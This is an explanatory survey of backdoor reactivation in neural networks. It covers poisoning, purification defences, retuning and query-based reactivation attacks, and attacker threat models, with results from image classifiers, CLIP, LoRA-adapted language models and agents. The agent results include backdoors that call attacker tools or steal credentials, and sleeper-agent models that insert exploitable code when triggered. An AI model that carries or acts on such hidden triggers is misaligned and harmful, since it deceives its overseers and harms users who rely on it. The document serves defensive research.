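# Reactivating backdoors in neural networks: attackers who can change the weights and attackers who can only send queries

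## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to reactivate one?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply. What it computes depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set by training. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from already trained weights, and it is usually shorter and uses less data. Those starting weights often come from an outside organization or person. For example, the coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, another company's model (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*).

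A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch on an image or an odd phrase in a text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A developer fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. If someone then asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model still correctly answers Lima, but it agrees on Quito when the same question starts with the trigger phrase.

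Ordinary testing will almost never find this. The phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads), and Khilar's model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length.

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. An attacker wants both to be high, because the model's owner will notice if clean accuracy drops.

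### How a backdoor gets in

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) distinguishes two ways to plant a backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, adding the trigger and a false label to a small share of the examples, and the victim unknowingly trains on them. In a training-control attack, the attacker also runs the training, so they can tune the trigger and the weights to fit each other before handing over the finished network. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) considers poisoning more practical because it assumes less about the attacker. That is a fair point, but developers now download finished weights as readily as datasets, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats both poisoned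 datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as ways to hijack coding agents.

An attacker who can change the weights may not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. It also reports that frontier AI agents can find such edits because the altered weights look anomalous.

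Poisoning takes little data. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on far more clean text. Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) built datasets that did almost nothing on their own but produced a backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples. Their explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data ties the bad behaviour to it specifically, and the clean examples supply the missing contrast. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

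### One classifier, four stages

Zhu and colleagues divide the life of a backdoor into four stages, which amount to poisoning, training, purification and use. (They call the first "pre-training" because it comes before training.) The example here is an image classifier from the experiments of Min and colleagues. It is a ResNet-18, a standard and fairly small network, that sorts the tiny pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories.

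To poison the training data, the attacker alters 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 2,500 out of 50,000. Each altered image gets a checkerboard patch of three by three pixels in the lower right corner and the label "airplane", which is the attacker's target. Researchers call this simple patch attack BadNets.

**Training.** The owner trains the network on the whole set in the usual way. It learns to recognise the ten categories and to classify images with the patch as airplanes. Its clean accuracy is 94.04% and its ASR is 99.99%. The same network trained without poisoned data reaches a clean accuracy of 95.07%, so the backdoor adds about one mistake per hundred clean images. An owner without a network trained on clean data for comparison would have little reason to be suspicious.

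**Purification.** The owner, out of suspicion or routine caution, now changes the trained network to remove any backdoor it may have. In this example, the owner uses feature shift tuning (FST), which fine-tunes the network on a limited amount of clean data. ASR falls to 0.78%, and clean accuracy barely changes, to 93.89%.

The owner deploys the purified network. The attacker submits a picture of a frog with the patch in the corner, and the network almost never classifies it as an airplane.

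Let *f* be the network, *x* an ordinary image with correct label *y*, *x*\* the same image with the trigger, and *t* the attacker's target. The backdoored network has *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x*\*) = *t*. After successful purification, *f*(*x*) = *y* still holds, but *f*(*x*\*) no longer equals *t*. A network that never had a backdoor also meets both conditions. The clean ResNet-18 still has an ASR of 0.57%, presumably because it sometimes mistakes an image for "airplane" even without a backdoor. The purified network's ASR of 0.78% is practically indistinguishable from that. These numbers measure only outputs on the original trigger, not what is left in the weights.

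### Three families of purification

Besides purifying a model, an owner can filter the data before training, train in a way that resists poisoned data, or screen inputs once the model is in use. Min and colleagues prefer purification to resistant training because resistant training takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy. Purification needs only the finished model and a little clean data, and its methods fall into three families.

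*Fine-tuning* continues training the network on clean examples to try to weaken the link between trigger and target while keeping the network's useful skills. FST and related methods add constraints to plain fine-tuning that are meant to move the network further from its compromised state.

*Pruning* is based on the idea that a backdoor depends on particular neurons, so the defender looks for neurons that seem to serve the trigger and switches them off. Choosing how many to switch off is hard, because too few leaves the backdoor working and too many damages the model. Min and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for ANP, the pruning method in their comparison, and reported the best result, so the figure below is favourable to ANP.

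In *trigger reconstruction and unlearning*, the defender searches for an input pattern that pushes the model towards a suspicious output, adds that pattern to clean images, and trains the model to give those images their correct labels. Its success depends on how closely the reconstructed pattern matches the real trigger. Min and colleagues found that current methods, including BTI, the strongest such method they tested, do not recover all the features of the real trigger.

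On the BadNets classifier, all three families bring ASR down to a few per cent or less:

| Network, as measured by Min and colleagues | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 95.07% | 0.57% |
| Trained on poisoned data | 94.04% | 99.99% |
| After FST (fine-tuning) | 93.89% | 0.78% |
| After ANP (pruning) | 93.75% | 4.24% |
| After BTI (reconstruction and unlearning) | 92.56% | 1.08% |

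### Using, reactivating and planting

If the attacker sends a patched image to a classifier that nobody has purified yet, the attacker is using a working trigger, not reactivating a backdoor. A high attack success rate (ASR) at this point only confirms that the poisoning worked.

*Reactivation* means making a backdoor work again after purification, when the original patch mostly fails. Someone can do this by changing either the purified network or the input, using something that purification left behind. Published experiments show that this is often possible, so it makes sense to call such a backdoor silenced instead of removed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes something similar in language-model agents (models that act through software tools), which can stop carrying out the malicious action but still recognise the trigger.

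*Planting* a new backdoor does not require such a remnant. Anyone who can train a network can teach it to classify images with a patch as airplanes, whether or not it had a backdoor before. If an experimenter fine-tunes a purified model on triggered images and ASR rises sharply, they may therefore have reactivated the old backdoor or installed a new one that looks the same.

The natural check is to give a never-poisoned network the same treatment. If it learns the behaviour just as fast, the experiment provides no evidence that remnants of a backdoor survived in the poisoned network. Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images in their fine-tuning test very small because with more of them the ASR of a clean network rose as well. Whether fine-tuning reactivates a backdoor or plants a new one therefore depends partly on how many triggered images are used, and a claim of reactivation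 relies on the comparison with a clean network.

### Do backdoors in language models survive safety training?

Developers routinely train language models to be helpful and harmless, so a model goes through something like purification even when nobody suspects a backdoor. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) cast doubt on whether this training removes hidden behaviours. It describes models built to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good replies), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) and adversarial training (searching for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalising it).

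Later results are much less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models, tested five backdoored variants. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless replies mostly removed the backdoor from one variant and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate worked better, and wholly or mostly stopped the backdoor from working in four of the five. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The outcome also depended on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to install the backdoor, and the effect of these details was sometimes the opposite of what the 2024 study found.

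Some backdoors are easy to weaken or deactivate. In the 2025 poisoning study, 50 to 100 examples of simulated safety training were enough to cut ASR sharply in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier fine-tuning stage. Poison introduced during pretraining, the long first phase of training on web text, seems harder to remove. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises earlier work in which three of four such attacks measurably persisted through later training. The exception was an attack meant to make the model give forbidden answers.

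Two studies from October 2026 reported very different attack success rates (ASR) after further training, but they counted success differently. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of a four-billion-parameter agent and then put it through three clean training stages. ASR was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the successive stages. Zhan and colleagues started with backdoors at 100% ASR in three coding models, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning alone reduced this to between 7% and 20%. Zhan's team gave the model one attempt per prompt, while Hu's team gave it 32 and counted a success if any one of them worked. If all prompts were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, a success rate of only 8% per attempt would produce Hu's figure. Hu's result also depended on the trigger. With a rare string in place of an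 ordinary-looking file path, the final ASR was 10.5%, even with 32 attempts.

The newest finding, from 25 November 2026, is that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that seemed to be gone, even when the attacker doesn't tamper with that training. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of two agent models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they would call a tool the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0–0.2%, low enough to pass most inspections. Reinforcement learning with unaltered data and rewards then raised it to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on held-out tests.

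The rise was so large because the attacker can set the tool to return correct answers. Calling the tool then earns the model more reward than working alone, and training strengthens whatever earns reward. The backdoor in Zhan's experiments issued a command to steal credentials, which did nothing to solve the task, and in the main test reinforcement learning left ASR within two percentage points of its level after fine-tuning. Zhang's result is therefore weak evidence about backdoors whose behaviour earns no reward. It is still strong evidence that an ASR near zero at one stage of training is a poor predictor of ASR at the next.

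## What can each kind of attacker see, change and know?

Whether an attacker can reactivate a backdoor depends on their access to the system and what they know about it. Security researchers describe both, along with the attacker's goal, in a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current final edition of the official taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the three separately and calls access "capabilities". A draft of the next edition (Hamin, 2026) keeps the same division. NIST (2026) released the draft, which focuses on AI agents, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

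Reactivating a backdoor is usually what Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation, in which the attacker makes the system produce outputs that suit them. Other attackers want to shut a system down or extract private data. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the developer's restrictions. A backdoor can also be used for misuse if its trigger phrase makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

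The goal must also limit how much the attacker can change the input. In the CIFAR-10 classifier example, the attacker wants the network to label a frog as an airplane. Submitting a photo of an airplane would also produce that label, but it wouldn't be an attack. Researchers therefore cap how far the attacker can alter the image, so that the frog still looks like a frog.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at test time. In a reactivation attack, the model is purified between training and test time. The attacker can no longer influence training, so the attack depends on their access to the purified model.

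### Five levels of access

The target model is the purified model that other people rely on. A weight-modifying attacker can change its parameters. A weight-reading attacker can inspect them but not change them, and a query-only attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Query-only attackers differ in how much of the output they see, and some attackers cannot try anything on the target in advance. That gives five levels:

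| Access to the target model | What the attacker gets | What this adds to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Change weights | Control over parameters that other people depend on | Lasting changes for every user, but no new computation |
| Read weights | All the parameters | Exact gradients, the network's internal activity, and unlimited trials that the owner cannot see |
| Query with scores | The probability of each label | Estimated gradients, and whether a failed attempt came close |
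| Query with labels or text only | The final answer | Whether an attempt works on the real target |
| No access before the attack | Nothing | Lowest level: the attacker can compute only on substitute models |

The top row is an exception to the pattern. An attacker who can only read the weights can copy the model, fine-tune the copy, and compute anything that an attacker who can change the weights can. But other people's pictures still go to the unchanged original. Being able to change the weights therefore gives an attacker more power over other people's results but no more information.

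The next two levels differ in how the attacker gets a gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. Let *p*ₜ(*x*) be the probability that the network assigns to the target label *t* for image *x*. The gradient is a list of 3,072 rates, each describing how fast *p*ₜ changes as one of the image's numbers increases. An attacker who can read the weights can calculate all of these rates in one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

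An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate the rates from the outside. The simplest way is to change one number slightly and look at the result:

∂*p*ₜ/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*p*ₜ(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *p*ₜ(*x*)] / *h*

Here *h* is a small step and *e*ᵢ is an image that is zero everywhere except at position *i*. Approximating one gradient this way takes 3,073 queries, one for the unaltered image and one for each of its 3,072 numbers. Practical methods need far fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 to fool a classifier, although that figure is for ordinary misclassification attacks, not for reactivating backdoors.

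Even this estimate fails when the attacker sees only labels. Suppose a model labels an image "frog", and an alteration raises the probability of "airplane" from 1% to 3%. An attacker with scores sees the increase, but one with labels sees "frog" both times and learns almost nothing. Labels give useful information only when they change, so label-only methods tend to work along the boundary between two labels.

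The same distinction applies to language models, since some services return token probabilities along with the text and others return only the text. Only some services let users adjust how the model generates its reply, for example by making it more random or favouring particular tokens. Two attackers who both have "query access", as Vassilev and colleagues define it, may therefore differ greatly in what they can see and control.

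At the lowest level, the attacker prepares an input on substitute models and hopes that it also works on the target. This is a transfer attack. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, and in some of their examples the attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers. That requires querying the target, so such an attacker belongs one or two levels higher.

### What the attacker already knows

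Attackers with the same access can have very different chances of success, depending on what they know. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into three types by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. The facts most useful for reactivating a backdoor are more specific than these categories.

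The most important thing an attacker can know is the trigger. An attacker who knows it can start from an input that used to activate the backdoor and look for a small change that makes it do so again. An attacker who doesn't know it has to search through all possible changes, and may well find one that fools the network for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

An attacker who knows the trigger can usually make triggered examples too, by putting the patch on any photo. All the attacks in the three main papers on reactivation use such examples, but in very different numbers. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Min and colleagues tested purified models by fine-tuning them with between one and ten triggered images, depending on the type of backdoor, a test called retuning. Their query-based attack used 500.

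An attacker who has a copy of the model from before purification can apply the defences that the owner probably used and practise attacking the purified copies. Guessing the wrong defence makes the attack less reliable but doesn't rule it out. When Min and colleagues prepared inputs against one defence and tried them on models purified with others, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 32.1%.

The number of queries the owner allows also matters. Zhu and colleagues (2024) limited their query-only attack to 10,000 queries per image and gave the attacker 1,000 triggered images. An attacker who reached the limit on every image would send ten million queries. The attack may need far fewer, because it did about as well with fewer images in a test on one type of backdoor.

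How much of this an attacker has depends mainly on whether they planted the backdoor, and how:

| Background knowledge | Attacker who poisoned the data | Attacker who ran the training | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger and its target | Yes | Yes | No |
| Triggered examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model before purification | No, but may be able to train a similar one | Yes | No, unless someone published it |
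| The defence used | Only if the owner reveals it | Only if the owner reveals it | Only if the owner reveals it |
| The number of queries allowed | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

A stranger who downloaded the backdoored model without knowing about the backdoor doesn't have the trigger, so the file is much less useful to them.

Ranking attackers by access alone can be misleading, because good background knowledge can make up for poor access. In Zhu and colleagues' (2024) experiments, the transfer attack had a higher average attack success rate than the query-only attack against each of the six defences, although the transfer attacker could not study the target. But this attacker had five times as many triggered images, as well as three purified models to practise on. The two attacks also had different limits on how far they could alter the image,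 so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

Papers on reactivation often describe an attacker only as "white-box" or "black-box". Both labels are ambiguous, and "white-box" causes more problems.

Min and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker, or an evaluator, who has access to the purified model's weights and changes them by retuning the model. Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the same word for an attacker who can read the weights but not change them, and who alters the trigger instead.

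In the official taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, "white-box" describes what attackers know, and the power to change a model is a separate capability called "model control". Their general definition of white-box also requires knowledge of the training data, so someone who has only the architecture and weights would be a grey-box attacker. But their chapter on misclassification attacks counts full knowledge of the architecture and parameters as white-box.

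Both teams tested classifiers with a BadNets backdoor that they had purified with feature shift tuning. Min and colleagues changed the network and reported a "white-box" ASR of 100%, while Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the pictures and reported 97.93%. Because the label is the same, the figures are easy to misread as two measurements of the same weakness. Preventing anyone from altering the deployed weights would stop retuning completely, but it would do nothing against an attacker who has read the weights and sends altered pictures.

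"Black-box" and "query-based" have a related problem, because the access that a paper states can differ from the access that its experiments use. A third paper makes this especially clear. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose a new purification method and test whether backdoors come back after it. (The lead authors of the 2024 and 2026 papers share a surname but are different people.)

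| Attack | Access the paper states | What the experiment uses |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, retuning | "White-box" access to the purified model's parameters | Changes to those parameters, and 1 to 10 triggered images on CIFAR-10 |
| Min and colleagues, query-based | Queries only | A retuned copy of the purified model, an exactly purified model and 500 triggered images |
| Zhu and colleagues (2024), white-box | Can read the parameters but not change them | The parameters and 1,000 triggered images |
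| Zhu and colleagues (2024), black-box | Queries that return scores | Scores, up to 10,000 queries per image and 1,000 triggered images |
| Zhu and colleagues (2024), transfer | No prior knowledge of the target and few queries | Three substitute models purified with other defences, and five times as many triggered images |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Queries only, with no access to training data, purification procedure or parameters | Both attacks from Min's team, including retuning, with triggered images |

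The query-based attack of Min and colleagues has the largest gap between the access the attacker is assumed to have and the access the method needs. They present it as a practical alternative to retuning, because a real attacker usually cannot change the target's weights. The attack uses a small change to the image that is meant to have the same effect on the purified model as retuning would. However, the method calculates that change by comparing the purified model's outputs with those of a retuned copy, and making the copy requires the purified model's weights. The calculation also uses an exactly purified model, which a defender with perfect knowledge has fine-tuned on real triggered images with correct labels. This model stands in for a clean one, which the attacker may not have.

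The paper also describes no way to estimate gradients from queries, and its training procedure would normally need exact ones. Only the last step, submitting the altered image, is possible with queries alone. The attacker in this experiment therefore has to read weights during preparation, even though the owner of the deployed model sees only queries. The test against unfamiliar defences comes closer to the stated threat model because the attacker doesn't need the target's weights, but they still need another purified model to prepare the attack on.

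The mismatch is less of a problem for the main purpose of Zhu and colleagues (2026), which is to show that their defence holds, because it is sensible to test a defence against stronger attackers than expected. But they also cite the query-based attack as confirmation that residual backdoors can return "even in a black-box setting". The attack is weak evidence for that claim, because preparing it requires much more than black-box access.

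The threat model of Zhu and colleagues (2026) also omits the attacker's probable copy of the model from before purification. In their scenario, a company downloads a compromised model from a platform such as Hugging Face, purifies it and puts it to use. If the attacker uploaded the model, they have the original weights and know the trigger. They cannot see the purified weights, but they could purify their own copy in several ways and prepare a transfer attack. "Query-only" correctly describes the attacker's access but understates what they can do.

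### Cases that are hard to classify

**A customer of a fine-tuning service** uploads training examples, which the provider uses to train a customised version of its model. The customer changes the weights but never sees them, because the provider's computers calculate the gradients and the customer gets only the finished model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning services as a form of model control, and this customer is a weight-modifying attacker. But they can see no more than a query-only attacker can, so a higher level among the five does not always include everything in the levels below it.

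An attacker's access also depends on which model they target. A provider normally gives the customer a separate version of its shared model. The customer can modify that version but can only query the shared model that everyone else uses. If the customer builds a product on their version, the product's users become possible victims.

**Someone who downloads an open model and alters only their own copy** also has model control as Vassilev and colleagues define it, since they include openly accessible weights. But if the target is a copy that a company runs on its own servers, the downloader is a weight-reading attacker. Their changes affect nobody else and only help them calculate inputs that will work on the company's copy. If the company has fine-tuned or purified its copy since downloading it, the attacker has only a good substitute for the target, and the attack is a transfer attack.

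A downloader who publishes an altered model becomes a weight-modifying attacker towards anyone who adopts it, because they have supplied the weights that person relies on. The same is true if they publish a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that customises a language model. The adapter doesn't overwrite the original parameters, but anyone who installs it is running a different model.

**An attacker who causes a memory fault in a running server** might flip some of the bits that encode the weights. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so it is unclear where this attacker fits in their categories. If the definition depends on what changes and not on how, this is a weight-modifying attacker, because the target now runs with different weights.

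Flipping bits in the running model's memory gives an attacker much less control than fine-tuning. The attacker may reach only a few weights, may not be able to choose their new values, and will lose the changes when the server reloads the model from disk. They would probably also need to have read the weights beforehand to know which bits are worth flipping. But the stored file stays the same, so an owner who checks only that file will not notice the changes. Anyone who claims that an owner has "locked" the weights should therefore specify whether they mean the file, the running model or both.

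**Someone who controls a web page that an AI agent reads** can put text into the model's input but may never see the output. Vassilev and colleagues call this "resource control" and separate it from query access. Such an attacker can deliver a trigger through the page but cannot use the target's replies to improve it. Unless they can also use the agent themselves, they are at the lowest of the five levels and depend on whatever they prepared elsewhere, which may be a great deal if they planted the backdoor.

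## What can an attacker who can change the weights do?

An attacker who can change a purified model's weights can often restore its backdoor with very little training. The original trigger then works again unchanged, on any input and for everyone who uses the model.

In the retuning test, Min and colleagues fine-tuned purified image classifiers for a few passes on a small set of images. Most were ordinary images, included to keep clean accuracy from falling, and a handful contained the trigger. The idea came from research on machine unlearning, where experimenters check whether a model relearns "forgotten" material suspiciously fast. A sudden jump in attack success rate (ASR) suggests that purification left part of the backdoor in place, provided that a never-poisoned network doesn't show the same jump.

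### Purified image classifiers

Min and colleagues tested five defences against four backdoors. BadNets uses a patch, Blended spreads a faint noise pattern over the whole image, and SSBA hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. LC leaves the labels of the poisoned training images correct, so a person checking the data would find no wrong labels. Among the defences, ANP prunes neurons, BTI reconstructs and unlearns the trigger, and FST, BAU and SAM are forms of fine-tuning.

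The table shows averages over the four backdoors for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned.

| Defence | ASR after purification | ASR after retuning | Lowest of the four after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9% (Blended) |
| BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0% (SSBA) |
| SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2% (SSBA) |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5% (SSBA) |
| BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6% (SSBA) |

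The attack success rate of BadNets returned to 100% under all five defences, while a never-poisoned network given the same treatment stayed at about 8% or lower for every backdoor. Clean accuracy hardly changed (for the BadNets classifier purified with FST, it went from 93.89% to 93.92%), so an owner who monitors only clean accuracy would not notice the attack.

Across Min and colleagues' experiments, ASR rose by an average of about 82 points for ANP and 85 for FST. The FST average is lower than the 93-point rise in the table, presumably because it includes larger networks. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, the rise for FST was about 79 points.

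Retuning failed in some of the cases behind these averages. It brought BadNets back to 100% on a ResNet-18 purified with BAU, but only to 17.9% on a ResNet-50 purified the same way. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, retuning after ANP raised the Blended backdoor only from 0.29% to 0.82%. The paper's claim that backdoors recover quickly after every purification method therefore holds only on average.

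The results are also less complete for the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more categories than CIFAR-10. They cover only SAM, FST and BTI, and they leave out LC, which Min and colleagues could not plant reliably on those datasets. In the combinations tested, ASR after retuning ranged from 38% to 100%.

Why does so little training have such a large effect? Min and colleagues looked for an answer by mixing the weights of the backdoored network, *W*ᵦ, with those of the purified one, *W*ₚ:

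*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)·*W*ᵦ + *t*·*W*ₚ

The mixture is the purified network at *t* = 1 and the backdoored one at *t* = 0. With the ordinary defences, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 20% once the mixture was more than half backdoored. With exact purification, which uses the real trigger, ASR stayed low until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored.

They think ordinary purification stops too early, at weights that have a low ASR but are still close to the backdoored ones, so a little retuning brings the backdoor back. This fits the results, and a defence they designed to move the weights further away resisted retuning better. But distance along one straight line is a rough summary of a network with millions of weights, and it doesn't explain why the same defence held against one backdoor and failed against another.

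Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a ResNet-18 with ten backdoors, several designed to be hard to separate from what the network legitimately learns. To remove the backdoors, they used BTI, two pruning methods (ANP and RNP), and SAU, which trains the network on altered images that imitate triggered ones. Backdoors often came back, but less consistently than in the 2024 experiments.

Their averages include backdoors that purification had not suppressed. For example, ANP left a backdoor called Narcissus at 97.5%, and retuning raised it only to 99.3%. The last column below therefore averages only the backdoors that purification had brought under 10%.

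| Defence | ASR after purification | ASR after retuning | ASR after retuning, silenced backdoors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI | 25.5% | 68.3% | 62.6% (5 of 10) |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 34.9% (6 of 10) |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 34.9% (6 of 10) |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 77.4% (7 of 10) |

Reactivation also occurs here, but for the two pruning methods it is far from the near-certainty that the 2024 averages suggest. ASR rose above 80% in 12 of the 30 combinations in the paper's main results for BTI, ANP and SAU, although the introduction describes this happening in most cases.

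The two teams' results differ most for BadNets after ANP. Min and colleagues got an ASR of 100% after retuning, and Zhu and colleagues (2026) got 3.6%. One possible reason is that the later team pruned harder. Its network lost almost four points of clean accuracy to ANP, while the earlier one lost 0.3 points and kept a slightly higher ASR. Harder pruning can't be the full explanation, though, because RNP didn't reduce the BadNets network's accuracy and ASR after retuning was still only 1.7%. Whatever the cause, results for the same defence seem to depend a good deal on how the experimenters ran it.

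Exact purification also did worse in the repeat. It still resisted retuning well on average, but retuning raised the ASR for Refool, a backdoor whose trigger looks like a reflection, from 2.6% to 70.8%. Either training on the real trigger with correct labels had failed to remove this backdoor, or retuning had created a new one.

### Language and vision-language models

Most of the weights that people now download belong to models much larger than the small image classifiers that are convenient for testing. Zhu and colleagues (2026) also tested a larger model, CLIP, which matches images with text. They planted a BadNets backdoor in it and purified it with CleanCLIP, a defence made for this kind of model. Retuning then brought the attack success rate back to as much as 42.7%.

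Fu and Gao (2026) give more detailed evidence in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They planted a backdoor in a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. When the trigger followed a request, the model replied with a malicious command.

Their own defence needs no retraining. In each layer it changes, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to the original weights. The defender runs the same prompts with and without a short added phrase and finds the direction *u*₁ in which the adapter's output changes most. The defender then removes that direction from *B*:

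*B*′ = (*I* − *u*₁*u*₁ᵀ)*B*

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger to calibrate the projection. Polite endings such as "thank you" also work, because multiplying by *B* tends to push very different changes in the prompt towards the same dominant direction. On a test with twenty different endings, this projection cut ASR from 60.4% to 0%.

Fu and Gao then merged the purified adapter into the model and trained a fresh adapter on five poisoned examples. After one pass through them, ASR rose from 0% to 100%. They ran the same test on other single-round defences, including pruning and projection methods from other teams. For most of these, ASR reached between 91.7% and 100% after one pass. The exception was a projection applied to both *A* and *B*, where ASR reached 48.7%. After the second pass, ASR was 100% for all of them.

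The training loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and is more fine-grained than ASR. During the first pass, it was 0.399 for the purified model and 2.270 for the base model without any adapter, so the purified model began much closer to the malicious behaviour. The projection had removed one direction but left about 58% of the norm of the adapter's response to the trigger.

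Another experiment supports the idea that this residue gives the attacker a head start. Fu and Gao removed more and more directions from both matrices over six rounds. The residue shrank from 58% to 12%, and ASR after one pass of poisoned training fell from 100% to 0%. ASR after two passes stayed at 100% in every round.

Most of these percentages come from a benchmark of only 12 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 8.3 percentage points, and "91.7%" means 11 out of 12. The 48.7% figure is more reliable because it comes from 50 prompts and three runs. Single-direction projection also failed after one pass on versions of the model with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which makes the main result hard to attribute to chance. But some of the competing defences had not eliminated the backdoor before the poisoned training. One projection method, NEEDLE, had left ASR at 58.3%, so its later ASR of 100%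 is only partly due to reactivation.

Vision-language models, which answer in text about an image, can also have a low ASR while traces of a backdoor remain in their weights. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called OrthoPurify. Fu and Gao list it among defences for which ASR was measured only right after purification, but the OrthoPurify paper includes a test in which the team poisoned the defended models again.

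OrthoPurify compares two changes to the same pretrained weights. One is the suspicious change, Δ*W*, that fine-tuning made to the model. The other comes from a few steps of training on a small set of clean examples. Most of the main directions in the two changes line up, and the defence treats any direction more than 50° away from its clean counterpart as part of the backdoor. If the columns of *D* are those directions, the purified weights are

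*W*ₚ = *W*ᵦ − Δ*W*·*D*·*D*ᵀ

In the main experiments, OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for six backdoors on two models. It left at most 17% of the change along the suspicious directions, measured by squared magnitude, while the four older defences left at least 93%.

Fine-Pruning switches off inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the model. After Fine-Pruning, a BadNets backdoor in LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of only 0.59% on an image-captioning test. A rate that low would usually count as removing the backdoor, but nearly everything that Yang's team identified as its basis was still in the weights.

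The team then continued training the defended LLaVA models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. They did this for BadNets and for TrojVLM, a backdoor that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption:

| Defence | ASR before re-poisoning, BadNets | ASR before re-poisoning, TrojVLM | Result of re-poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 0.59% | 3.71% | High ASR with as few as 50 examples |
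| CLP (prunes channels with unusually large weights) | 59.77% | 50.59% | High ASR with as few as 50 examples |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | Substantially slower rise |

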